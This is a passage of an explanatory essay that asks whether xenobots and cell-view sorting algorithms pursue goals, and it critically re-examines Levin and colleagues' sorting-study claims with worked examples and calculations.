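# Do xenobots, anthrobots and sorting algorithms have goals of their own?

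## What does it mean to say that a simple system has a goal?

Biobots are small moving constructs that researchers make from living cells, using frog cells for xenobots and human airway cells for anthrobots. Some of the biologists who study them, most prominently Michael Levin of Tufts University, hold that biobots pursue goals that nobody gave them. They make a similar claim about something far simpler, short computer programs that sort lists of numbers. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) reported "implicit goal-seeking" and "the beginnings of minimal agency" in sorting programs they had written themselves. Critics argue that the observer supplies the goal, and that there is no goal to explain if the same behaviour is measured differently, compared with another baseline or described in plainer words.

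Part of the disagreement is over what "goal" means. Zhang and colleagues deliberately use the word in a minimal sense, to mean a state that a system tends to reach even when it is disturbed or obstructed. A system can have such a goal without awareness or a plan. Anyone can test for one by disturbing or obstructing the system and observing where it ends up. If an apparent goal disappears when the observer changes the measure, the comparison or the vocabulary, it was an artefact of observation.

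"Agency" is even less settled, and biologists and philosophers have no agreed definition of it, as Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* showed in 2026. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell defines agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own. The biologist Sonia Sultan and two co-authors require less. They say a living system has agency if it helps to keep itself going by regulating its own structure and activity as conditions change. James DiFrisco, a theoretical biologist, objects to applying the word to all of life, because it gets its meaning from how we talk about human intentions, beliefs and deliberation. All of them were discussing organisms, and a list of numbers is very different from an organism. Minimal agency is the least that a system must have to count as acting towards a goal, and each of these accounts sets a different minimum.

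The rival way to describe a simple system is as reactive dynamics, in which fixed local responses to present conditions explain everything the system does, without reference to a goal. Behaviour that looks clever can turn out to be reactive. Portia spiders make detours around obstacles while hunting, lose sight of the prey on the way, and appear to scan the terrain before they start. But the philosopher of biology Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts experiments that found no planning. At each moment the spider picks its direction based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and in practice it takes the most direct route by following that rule. The spider still reaches its prey despite obstacles, so it has a goal in the minimal sense. Both descriptions can be true of the same animal, which suggests that the minimal sense won't settle very much.

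### A ball, a thermostat and a wall

A ball released on the inside wall of a bowl rolls down, swings past the lowest point a few times and comes to rest there. A thermostat that a householder has set to 20 °C switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warmer. A woman on her way to the post office comes to a wall across the path and walks round it. Nearly everyone would say that the woman has a goal and the ball doesn't, but people disagree about the thermostat.

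The philosopher Ernest Nagel, building on work by Gerd Sommerhoff, identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity. Duke University's *Teleology*, a page on the biologist Daniel McShea's theory, defines persistence as the ability to recover from errors and plasticity as the ability to home in from multiple starting points. The woman shows both. A phone call or a wall delays her without changing where she ends up, and she could have reached the same place from her office instead of her house. The thermostat also shows both. If someone opens a window for a minute, the temperature dips and then returns to 20 °C, and the room reaches 20 °C whether it starts at 12 °C or 17 °C.

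Unfortunately, the ball also does well. It rolls back to the bottom after a flick, and it ends up there from any starting point on the side. A hard enough flick sends it over the rim, but the thermostat and the woman have limits too. A thermostat fails if someone leaves the windows open all January, and the woman fails if the wall is long enough.

If the ball has a goal, so does a cup of tea cooling to room temperature, and so does nearly everything else that settles into a steady state. "Goal" would then mean little more than "stable equilibrium", and the claim that biobots have goals could be true but uninteresting. If the ball has no goal, persistence and plasticity are not enough, and the definition of a goal needs some further condition.

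Nagel added a requirement that he called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the thing that does the correcting must be able to vary independently of the thing it corrects. A furnace meets this requirement because it can be off in a cold room, for example if someone has cut the wire. The ball does not, because its position on the slope fixes the force that pulls it back, by simple physical law.

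The requirement concerns what is inside the system, and it has to, because the motion alone may not be enough to go on. Suppose the bowl is full of syrup. Near the bottom, the ball then creeps at a speed proportional to its distance *x* from the lowest point:

d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*

Suppose also that a climate unit heats or cools a well-insulated room in proportion to the gap between the temperature *T* and the setting *T*\*:

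d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − *T*\*)

These are the same equation. In both cases the gap shrinks exponentially, and if *k* is the same, nobody could tell from a plot of the gap which system produced it. The difference shows only when someone interferes with the parts. The ball has no sensor, but the climate unit does, and a candle held under it will make the unit chill a room that was already at the right temperature.

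Okasha concludes that attempts to define goal-directedness by behaviour have failed. He argues that no such definition can at once rule out the marble in the bowl, single out one goal for a process, and allow for goals that the system never reaches. Many different goals fit the same behaviour. He thinks it is more promising to define goal-directedness by an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. The representation need not be conscious, and a thermostat's setting is perhaps the simplest candidate.

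### Going round, and correcting course

William James had proposed a more demanding test long before, in *The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918; preface dated 1890). Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever, although a short trip around the edge would bring them to the metal. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it or finds some other way. The filings' path is fixed, and whether they reach the end depends on accidents, whereas Romeo's end is fixed and he can change his path indefinitely. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which swims back down and explores until it finds the rim.

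(Zhang and colleagues retell the story with two magnets on either side of a small piece of wood. From it they take the idea of looking for moves that lead temporarily away from a goal.)

This is a stronger kind of plasticity than reaching the same end from many starting points, because it requires a new route when the old one is blocked. The ball can't do this. If you glue a ridge across the side of the bowl, the ball stays behind it. The thermostat can't either. If the boiler breaks, it goes on closing the same switch instead of keeping the room warm another way, such as by shutting the curtains.

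James, however, was looking for a criterion of mind, which is more than a minimal goal. He proposed the pursuit of ends by a choice of means, but one of his own examples shows how hard that criterion is to apply. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord. James declined to say whether they were right, and in his next chapter he compared the regularity of such a frog's movements to that of a jumping-jack on a string. Varying the means may be good evidence of a goal, but it doesn't by itself show what sort of machinery produces the variation.

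In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed to understand purpose through negative feedback, in which a system uses its current error to correct what it does next. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in this way.

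Their scheme defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then divides it in steps. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy and passive if not, as when somebody throws a stone. By this definition the ball in the bowl is passive, so the question of purpose does not arise. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, and relied on examples. A clock runs in an orderly way, but not towards a final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has its purpose built in, because signals from the target keep correcting its course. They used the word "teleological" only for behaviour under this kind of control. A frog's strike at a fly is too quick for any correction on the way,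 so they classed it as purposeful but not teleological.

The proposal removes the old worry that a goal would have to act backwards in time, since the torpedo's present error steers it. It also explains why some feedback systems fail. A system with too little damping overshoots, overcorrects, overshoots further the other way, and finally misses. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

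The feedback account also has a gap, which Okasha illustrates with a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The salmon is still heading for the stream, but the stream no longer exists and can't send it signals. One can repair the account by locating the goal in an inner setting, as with the thermostat, but then feedback *from the goal* is no longer the full explanation.

James's test and the feedback test give different results for the thermostat. James would class it with the filings because it has only one means of reaching its end, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues would class it with the torpedo because it corrects its own error. Zhang and colleagues call their definition of a goal cybernetic, after the field that the 1943 paper helped to found, but they describe the rules in their sorting programs as "purely open-loop with no feedback". The rules compare each number with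 others before moving it, but never check whether the move had the intended effect. By the 1943 standard, this behaviour is not teleological, even if the list ends up sorted.

### How readily people see goals

Human observers judge whether such systems have goals, and there is good evidence that they lean towards seeing goals. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened.

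One of the 34 viewers described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she slipped into calling the large triangle "he". All the others saw animate beings, usually people and in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, commonly about two men fighting over a woman. In a second group of 36, all but one called the large triangle something like aggressive, mean or a bully. Heider and Simmel had told this group to treat the shapes as persons, so the result is weak evidence that people do so unprompted, but it shows how closely they agree once they do. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes newer animations of 13 to 23 seconds that convey a wider range of social plots.

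The experiment shows that the look of the motion is enough to make people see a goal, even in pieces of cardboard that have none. It does not show that such readings are always mistaken. Heider and Simmel had planned every move, so the film did contain a chase in the sense that they had staged one. They used words like "fight" and "chase" to describe it themselves, because a purely geometrical account would have been too hard to follow. Goal talk can be a very good shorthand, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance turns it into a method.

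Zhang and colleagues would reply that people also miss goals that are there. They argue that people are practised at spotting intelligence in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds, but poor at spotting it in anything less familiar. That may well be right, and it is a reason to run tests that don't depend on observers' impressions, but it doesn't make the impression that a particular system has a goal any stronger as evidence.

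### Three questions

The dispute over biobots and sorting programs runs together three questions that have different answers even for household objects.

Under the minimal definition, a system needs only a target state to have a goal. Researchers can test for one by disturbing the system, starting it from elsewhere, and seeing where it goes. The ball in the bowl has a target state, so it meets this definition.

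Whether something in the system steers it towards that state is a separate question, and answering it requires examining the mechanism. The thermostat has a sensor, a setting and a switch, and one can tamper with each separately. Other cases are less clear. On McShea's theory, the field of sound spreading from a target ship directs a homing torpedo and surrounds it wherever it strays. Whether the steering is "in the system" then depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

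A further question is whether the goal is the system's own. The thermostat steers towards 20 °C because a householder set it to that temperature, and the torpedo steers towards a ship because a navy wanted the ship sunk. Levin sometimes claims that systems have goals of their own, as in his lecture on "intrinsic motivation" in systems that include engineered ones (Levin, in *Intrinsic motivation in evolved engineered and hybrid systems*). Some philosophers answer that only a system that keeps itself in existence by its own activity can have such goals. Nobody set a biobot's target as a householder sets a thermostat's, although somebody did choose the cells and the conditions in which they grew. In a sorting program, the ordered list is the programmer's goal if it is anyone's, which is why Zhang and colleagues emphasise behaviour that isn't written into their rules.

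## Do sorting algorithms pursue goals that nobody programmed?

Zhang and colleagues report two behaviours that they did not write into their sorting rules. Their lists of numbers sometimes became less sorted partway through sorting, and did so more when some of the numbers were stuck. When the numbers in one list followed different rules, those with the same rule tended to cluster for a while before dispersing. The three researchers posted the study as a preprint in December 2023, and *Adaptive Behavior* published it in 2024. The figures below come from the preprint.

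### Numbers that move themselves

The idea for the model comes from embryology. If a tadpole's facial features start out in the wrong places, they rearrange themselves as the tadpole turns into a frog. In the model, each number represents a piece of tissue, and its value gives the tissue's proper position between head and tail. Sorting the list from low to high represents moving the tissues into those positions.

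An ordinary sorting program has one controller that sees the whole list and moves the numbers about. In a cell-view sort there is no controller. Each number, or "cell", runs its own copy of a rule and moves itself. Zhang and colleagues adapted three textbook methods:

- **Bubble.** A cell compares itself with its two neighbours. It trades places with the left one if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with the right one if it is larger.
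- **Insertion.** A cell can see everything to its left but can trade places only with its left neighbour. It does so if it is the smaller of the two and the cells to its left are already in order.
- **Selection.** A cell has a target position, which at first is the leftmost place in the list. If the cell sitting there has a larger value, the two trade places, however far apart they are. If it has a smaller value, the target shifts one place to the right.

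A cell's algotype is the rule it follows, which stays the same throughout a run. The lists had 100 cells, and the averages come from 100 runs of each experiment. In some runs, one, two or three cells were frozen, so they failed to move when they should have under their rule. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it. An immovable one takes part in no swaps.

Without frozen cells, all three kinds of list ended up in perfect order, as the programmers intended.

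### Going backwards to get ahead

The study's main measure of progress is Sortedness, the share of cells that are in the right order relative to their left neighbour, with the first cell counting as in order. A shuffled list starts at about 50% and a finished one stands at 100%. In between, the curve is not always smooth. Delayed gratification is a fall in Sortedness followed by a larger rise, and the study measures it as

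*D* = (rise − fall) / fall

where the fall is an unbroken run of losses and the rise is the unbroken run of gains that follows. If Sortedness drops by 2 points and then climbs by 3, *D* is 0.5. (The legend to one of the figures divides the rise by the fall without subtracting first, which would make every value larger by exactly 1. The reported averages fit the formula given here better, since a list that ends in perfect order can hardly be regaining only a quarter of what it loses.)

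These are the averages for the two cell-view rules that showed a trend:

| Frozen cells | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Insertion | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

Selection sort had the highest values of the three, but they showed no clear relation to the number of frozen cells.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that going backwards is not impressive in itself, since a random walker will sometimes step away from its destination and later arrive. They argue that backtracking counts as a way of solving problems only if it happens specifically in response to barriers. Backtracking increases with the number of frozen cells, so they conclude that bubble and insertion sort use it "in a context-sensitive manner". They find this more remarkable because the rules are open-loop, meaning they use no feedback. They suggest that feedback might have done harm,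 because a program that required steady progress might never have gone backwards when necessary.

Delayed gratification increases with the number of obstacles, but the increase is small compared with the level when there are none. With no obstacles, bubble sort already has about two thirds of its three-obstacle value (0.24 of 0.37), and insertion sort has more than nine tenths (1.10 of 1.19). The trend also appears in the traditional versions of both methods, where a single controller moves everything, and traditional selection sort shows more delayed gratification than its cell-view counterpart. So whatever the index measures, it doesn't depend on each number controlling its own moves.

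An example with four numbers shows where the baseline comes from. The study doesn't include this example or the inversion calculations based on it. An inversion is a pair of numbers, adjacent or not, that are in the wrong order.

| List | Sortedness | Inversions |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

At the start, only the 1 is smaller than its left neighbour. The bubble rule swaps the 4 and the 1, and now both the 1 and the 3 are smaller than their left neighbours. Two more swaps sort the list. Sortedness has fallen by 25 points and then risen by 50, so *D* is 1. Yet there was no obstacle, and every swap corrected a pair that was out of order.

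The inversion count falls by exactly one whenever two neighbours in the wrong order trade places. The swap changes only their order relative to each other, because every other number in the list is still on the same side of both. The inversion count is therefore also the number of neighbour swaps still needed to sort the list, which makes it a literal measure of the distance to the goal for rules that only swap neighbours. Bubble and insertion sort never move away from their goal by this measure, whether or not some cells are frozen.

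Sortedness can fall after a correct swap because it is based only on adjacent pairs, and a swap gives both cells a new outer neighbour. If the values of both outer neighbours lie between those of the swapped cells, the swap repairs one adjacent pair and spoils two. For example, swapping 4 and 1 turns 2, 4, 1, 3 into 2, 1, 4, 3. Of the 12 ways to order four numbers so that the middle pair is wrong, 2 have this property. In a freshly shuffled list, about one in six correct swaps between cells with neighbours on both sides therefore lowers Sortedness.

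The study's swap counts support this argument. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and shuffling leaves half of them inverted on average, which is 2,475. If each swap removes exactly one inversion, a run should also take 2,475 swaps on average. The reported averages are 2,448.8 for cell-view bubble sort, 2,482.8 for insertion sort and 2,476.02 for lists that mix the two. The expected standard error for 100 shuffled lists is about 17, so all three averages are consistent with 2,475. The starting list fixes the number of swaps regardless of which version sorts it, which explains why Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in swaps between the traditional and cell-view versions of these methods.

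Selection sort needs a separate argument because distant cells can swap places. Under the rules as stated, a cell's target never lies to its right, so each swap moves a smaller number left and a larger one right. This removes the inversion between those two numbers. It also removes two more for every number that lies between them in both position and value, because that number was on the wrong side of both and is now on the correct side. So selection sort can't increase the number of inversions either, and it sorts a shuffled list in far fewer swaps, 1,095.5 on average.

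By another reasonable measure, though, the number of swaps still needed to sort the list, selection sort often goes backwards. If any two cells may trade places, sorting 100 numbers never requires more than 99 swaps, and a shuffled list requires about 95 on average. Each swap raises or lowers the number still needed by one. A typical run uses 1,095.5 swaps, so about 500 of them must raise that number, even with no frozen cells present. An observer using this measure would see hundreds of sacrifices in a run where an observer counting inversions would see none.

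I think no measure is privileged, so Sortedness is as legitimate as inversions, but the claim still fails.

The claim was that the list retreats from its goal. If the retreat appears under some measures but not others, it is an artefact of observation. Sortedness is also a weak measure here because no cell's rule refers to it. A cell compares values and makes the same swap whether the sortedness of the whole list rises or falls.

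### Getting past a frozen cell

The paper's case rests on the trend. Its example is a short list in which a cell with the value 3 cannot reach the third position, because a frozen cell occupies it, and goes to the fourth instead. Sortedness drops, then recovers once the 5 and the 6 have traded places. The list 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 3 fits this description if the 4 is frozen and cannot be moved. The 3 trades places with the 5, giving 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5. Then the 5 and the 6 swap, giving 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6. Sortedness goes from 83% to 67% and back to 83%, while the inversion count falls from 3 to 2 to 1.

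The 3's move does resemble going round an obstacle, because it ends up beyond a cell that blocked its place. But only selection sort allows this, because it alone lets a cell jump. Under the bubble and insertion rules, cells swap only with their neighbours, so nothing gets past an immovable cell, and a movable one is no barrier because an active neighbour can swap with it. This is a problem for the argument from context. Delayed gratification rises with the number of frozen cells under the bubble and insertion rules, which don't allow detours, but shows no clear trend under selection sort, which does.

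It is less clear why the index rises in bubble and insertion sort. A frozen cell prevents some swaps and changes the order of others, and either effect could alter the size of the dips in Sortedness even if the algorithm is not sensitive to barriers. One way to find out would be to compare the lists with a null model, a goal-free process that faces the same obstacles. A natural choice would be a program that swaps randomly chosen pairs of wrongly ordered neighbours, but this is hardly different from the cell-view bubble rule.

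The number of errors left at the end of a run is easier to explain. Zhang and colleagues count a cell as an error if it is smaller than its left neighbour. They report that when some cells were frozen, the cell-view sorts finished with fewer errors than the traditional ones, which they interpret as tolerance to damage. For cell-view bubble sort with immovable cells, one can calculate the number of errors in advance, though they do not do this.

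An immovable frozen cell divides the list into compartments. Nothing can cross between them, so each compartment sorts itself as if it were a separate list. Errors can remain only at the edges, where the frozen cell may be smaller than its left neighbour, larger than its right neighbour, or both. Each frozen cell therefore causes at most two errors.

Most frozen cells will come close to this ceiling. If the compartment to the left has *n* cells, sorting puts the largest of them next to the frozen cell. The two are in the right order only if the frozen value is larger than all *n*, which has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). The same reasoning applies to the right side. Averaging over random positions in a list of 100 gives the expected values below.

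| Immovable frozen cells | Most errors possible | Expected errors | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.35 | 5.37 |

Bubble-sorting a list with frozen cells gives very nearly the same result as bubble-sorting a few separate lists, so no competency is needed to explain it.

Selection sort does better with immovable cells, with 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 errors, again because its cells can jump. All the active cells get into order around the frozen ones, so each frozen cell adds at most one error by being in the wrong place.

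The results for movable frozen cells are more puzzling. Under the bubble rule, an active cell in a wrongly ordered pair would start a swap, so the pair can stay that way only if both cells are frozen. One, two or three frozen cells should therefore leave at most 0, 1 or 2 errors. The reported averages are 0, 0.8 and 2.64, and the last is more than the stated rules allow. The program may differ from its description in some detail, or some runs may have stopped early.

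### Why cells with the same rule gather together

Levin finds clustering the most surprising result. Each cell in a list received one of two or three algotypes at random. The lists still ended up fully sorted, but during sorting, cells with the same algotype stood next to each other more often than expected by chance, even though no cell can detect its own algotype or any other cell's.

The measure is the share of cells whose neighbour has the same algotype. By chance this is about one half with two equally common types, and one third with three. As a control, Zhang and colleagues also ran lists in which the cells carried two labels but followed the same rule. The peaks were as follows:

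| Mix | Peak with different rules | Peak with identical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| All three | 0.62 | none given |

The main results need to be compared with the controls, because meaningless labels can also produce a peak of 0.65. The share of matching neighbours fluctuates during a run, so its peak is higher than its usual level. The peaks exceed those of the controls by 0.07 for bubble with selection, 0.04 for bubble with insertion and 0.12 for selection with insertion. With 100 runs these differences are probably real, provided that both sets of peaks were calculated in the same way, which the study doesn't make clear. They are much smaller than the gap between the peaks and one half. The three-way mix may well show the strongest effect, since its chance level is only one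 third, but it has no control.

Differences in speed could produce clusters without any cell responding to another's type. Take a list of bubble and selection cells.

1. At the start the types are evenly mixed along the list.
2. A selection cell with a small value can jump to the left end in a single swap. A bubble cell with an equally small value has to get there one place at a time.
3. Early in the run, small-valued selection cells have therefore taken over much of the left end, while many small-valued bubble cells are still on their way.
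4. Since one region now has more than its share of selection cells, the rest of the list has more than its share of bubble cells. In both regions a cell is likely to have a neighbour of its own type.
5. Later the bubble cells arrive and move in among the selection cells. In the finished list position depends only on value, and value has nothing to do with type, so the clusters are gone.

A partial imbalance would be enough to produce the reported peak for this mix, at which about 72% of neighbours match. For example, selection cells could make up 83% of one half of the list and 17% of the other.

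Zhang and colleagues tested much the same explanation by giving the 100 cells only ten different values, with ten cells for each. Cells with equal values can stand in any order in a sorted list, so clusters no longer have to break up at the end. In mixes that included selection sort, clustering now lasted to the end of the run, with average final clustering values of 0.65 for bubble with selection and 0.70 for insertion with selection. (A later passage gives 0.69 and 0.71.) In the mix of bubble and insertion sort, however, clustering peaked at 0.63 only 13% of the way through the run and then declined, although the required order did not force the clusters apart.

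The researchers concluded from this that differences in efficiency can explain the clustering, since selection sort needs far fewer swaps than the other two algorithms, which need about the same number. This reading of the data is sensible but easy to miss, because the paper's discussion later describes the cells as behaving as though they had "a strong affinity for each other".

The explanation does not account for the mix of bubble and insertion cells, whose excess over the control is small but apparently not zero. The two rules need the same number of swaps because each swap removes one inversion, but that total does not show how quickly any given cell moves. Bubble cells are active all over the list from the beginning. An insertion cell waits until everything to its left is in order, so those towards the right may stay idle for most of the run unless a bubble cell pushes them. The two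 types therefore differ a lot in when they move. A few more runs could show whether this difference is enough to produce an excess of 0.04, for example by giving every cell the bubble rule and making half of them slower.

### Lists at cross-purposes

In another experiment, one algotype sorted into increasing order and the other into decreasing order. All the lists started near 50% Sortedness, measured for increasing order, and none ended up fully sorted in either direction.

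| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | Final Sortedness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bubble | 42.5% |
| Bubble | Insertion | 73.73% |
| Insertion | Selection | 38.31% |

Bubble sort prevailed over both of the others, and selection sort over insertion sort. The cells also ended up more clustered than they began.

These lists test the minimal definition. A list of this kind that mixes bubble and insertion cells settles at about 74%, a number that nobody chose and that appears in no cell's rule. An observer who didn't know the rules might think the list was aiming for that value. If settling at a value were enough for having a goal, this would be a goal that nobody programmed, but the ball in the bowl would have a goal too. Zhang and colleagues come close to treating such a value as a goal when they say of the repeated-values experiment that the emergent behaviour can "aim for a specific parameter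 value", such as 0.69. Any process that stops has to stop at some value, so to show that 0.69 is a target, one would have to disturb the clusters, for example by reassigning the algotypes halfway through, and see whether the list returned to the same value. The study reports no such test.

### A drive, or a side effect?

Levin has since given the clustering more weight, in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, where he and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms discuss the sorting data in terms of explicit and implicit drives. On this reading, the program is for sorting, but it also clusters when it can. The original paper already draws a parallel with biobots. When researchers free cells from the influence of their neighbours in the body, the cells assemble into constructs with behaviour of their own, and repeated values similarly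 free the algotypes from the pressure to separate.

Levin has also proposed what the drive might be. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, he asked Friston whether cells might prefer neighbours of their own algotype because such neighbours are more predictable. Friston's free energy principle describes self-organising systems as if they minimised surprise. He was encouraging, and thought one could treat each number as a thing that senses its neighbours' values and broadcasts its own, and then describe the sorting as inference. But he also said that the free energy principle only describes systems that organise themselves, and that the talk of inference and purpose is optional, since one could simulate protein folding, for instance, without it.

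Goldstein, the study's second author, suggested in the same conversation that the list as a whole might tend to shorten its own description. If the first five cells share an algotype and so do the next three, listing the types takes fewer words than if they alternate at random. The description stays shorter only while the clusters last, and by the end of an ordinary run the types are as jumbled as they were at the start.

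The sorting rules contain no mechanism that would support the predictability hypothesis. A cell compares values, but it keeps no record of what its neighbour did last and could not act on one. Levin accepts that there is no explicit mechanism and asks whether the minimisation could be implicit. Perhaps it could, in the sense that the clusters look as they would if cells had such a preference. But the speed explanation accounts for most of the same clusters using only the rules, and it also explains why they are strongest in mixes that include selection sort.

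Brett Hall, who hosts the podcast TokCast, makes a more basic objection, which a forum user summarised in March 2026 (vladiim, in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*). The argument is that giving each number its own local rule replaces the familiar sorting algorithm with a new system of many interacting agents. People have known since John Conway's Game of Life in 1970 that simple local rules can produce complex patterns, so on this view it is no surprise that agents with different rules separate.

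The objection is right about clustering. A traditional sort applies one method to the whole list, so there are no algotypes to cluster, and Zhang and colleagues say the experiment is impossible in the classic version. It is therefore misleading to suggest that familiar sorting code had been clustering unnoticed. The objection has less force against delayed gratification, which the traditional versions also show. It also doesn't settle whether the new system has goals, since a new system can have them. And vladiim goes too far in treating the separation as expected, since bubble and insertion cells follow different rules but barely separate more than the control.

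Zhang and colleagues anticipate the comparison with the Game of Life. They write that "there is no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules, but they claim to have gone beyond familiar emergent complexity to emergent *competencies*. They say that such behaviour is extremely hard to predict, even if one can explain it afterwards. Their claim therefore depends largely on how surprising the results are. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) points out that words like "surprising" and "unexpected" seem to describe human judgements and not objective qualities, since someone might always claim to have expected the behaviour. In any case, the swap totals and the bubble-sort errors were predictable to within a few per cent. The clusters are harder to predict in detail, but so is the weather, and difficulty of prediction is no sign of a goal.

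According to vladiim, Levin also describes the clustering as "free compute", presumably because no line of the program is devoted to it. Lists that mix bubble and insertion cells take 2,476 swaps on average, all of them required for sorting, so any clustering in those lists takes no extra moves. That supports his description in one respect, but it also counts against calling the clustering a pursuit. No cell ever moves because of its neighbour's type, and the clusters come from the order in which the required swaps happen.

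There is little independent work on the model. *Self sorting cells* (swisstackle, 2023), a version written in C#, appeared within days of the preprint. An unaffiliated web page, *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, lets visitors watch cells that sort upwards compete with cells that sort downwards. As of October 2026, no independent replication with published measurements seems to have appeared, and the published criticism consists mostly of podcasts and forum posts.

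Zhang and colleagues draw one prediction about living things from the model. They expect that mixing stem cells from two flatworm species in one body would produce a patchwork of islands, each with the character of one species, even if the cells had no special molecules for sticking to their own kind. If speed produces the clusters, whether the prediction holds should depend on how differently the two kinds of cell move and on whether anything later breaks up the islands, as the final ordering breaks up clusters in a list without repeated values.

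## What do xenobots do, and does explaining it require goals?

Xenobots are harder to analyse than sorting programs, because nobody wrote the rules their cells follow. Accounts of them often use the language of goals. A xenobot "forages throughout its simple environment", according to *Mind the matter*, and *Wetware network-based AI* lists agency, persistence and goal-orientation among xenobots' capacities. "Forages", at least, is a poor choice of word, because a xenobot isn't looking for food as it swims around the dish. It has no gut, researchers don't usually feed it, and it lives on the yolk already in its frog embryo cells for roughly ten days to two weeks before it falls apart.

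### Skin, heart muscle and a search program

The earliest xenobots had a target, which people had chosen. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) wanted small bodies of frog cells that would travel as far as possible. Their program built virtual bodies from passive blocks, representing skin, and contracting blocks, representing heart muscle. It began with random bodies, simulated each one for ten seconds and measured how far it moved. It then replaced the poor performers with randomly altered copies of the better ones, and repeated this many times. The researchers ran the search 100 times from different starting points.

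The first winning designs bounded with no part touching the ground for 47% of each stride, which real tissue can't do. The researchers added water resistance and buoyancy to the simulation and randomised the timing of the contractions. After that, a body could score well only if its shape and the placement of its muscle turned randomly timed contractions into steady movement.

They built the chosen design by sandwiching heart tissue between layers of future skin and carving the result with forceps and a hot wire. They also blocked the growth of cilia, the beating hairs on some skin cells, so that only muscle pushing against the dish could move the construct. In 27 runs of ten minutes, six constructs moved in the direction the simulation had predicted (*P* < 0.01). When the researchers turned the same six upside down for another 22 runs, the constructs covered much less ground (*P* < 0.0001),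 as did the simulated body when inverted.

Shape and muscle explain these results without a goal. The muscle contracts, the lopsided body pushes harder one way than the other, and it creeps in that direction. The simulated body needed no sensor and no record of where it had been. A construct that aimed to cover ground and could adjust its movements might have compensated for being upside down, but these didn't. That doesn't prove they had no goal, since goal-directed systems can fail too, but it is what one would expect if shape determined how they moved.

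The simulation treated the timing of contractions as noise, so it left out how the living muscle cells synchronised, which helped the constructs move. Nobody had designed the cells to do this, but heart muscle cells also synchronise in a heart, where each contraction triggers the next through electrical contact between neighbours.

### Whose goal?

A goal connected with a xenobot could belong to its designers, to its cells or to the xenobot as a whole. Travelling as far as possible was a goal of the designers. Their program ranked designs by the distance each one travelled, which it calculated after each simulated run, but this score never became part of any design. The finished tissue has no setting for distance like the temperature setting in a thermostat.

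The cells are better candidates for having goals in the minimal sense. They stick together, close gaps and synchronise their contractions, even in arrangements not found in frogs. Kriegman and colleagues describe the "behavioral competence of individual cells" and the cells' tendency to cooperate in groups.

Claims that xenobots are agents, though, are usually about the whole construct. Supporting them would take evidence that the whole body has a target state beyond what its cells do locally anyway. It is easy to mistake a goal of the designers or the cells for a goal of the xenobot. A xenobot may travel well because designers selected its shape, and heal well because its cells are good at healing, without itself aiming to do either.

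### Swimmers that assemble themselves

Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues made xenobots that need no heart muscle in *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (2021). A researcher cuts a patch of tissue that would have become skin, called the animal cap, from the top of a frog embryo and leaves it in mild salt water. The patch forms a ball within a couple of hours. Over the next few days its surface grows cilia, and the ball starts to swim.

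This is close to what the same cells would have done in the embryo, whose skin also grows cilia. The embryo's cilia sit on a much larger body, but on a free ball of about 3,000 cells, their beating is enough to drive it through the water. If the cilia push harder on one side, the ball turns as it swims, which would explain the circles and spirals that xenobots typically trace.

More elaborate movements may have equally simple causes. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, which describes xenobots' capacity to learn as unknown, includes a picture of one orbiting a speck of matter. Pairs of the muscle-driven xenobots of 2020 did something similar. They would collide, stick together for a while, revolve several times and then part, as the simulation had also predicted. An orbit can therefore result from contact and propulsion alone. But this explanation doesn't predict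 how long an orbit should last or whether some specks should hold a xenobot better than others, and those details might reveal a preference.

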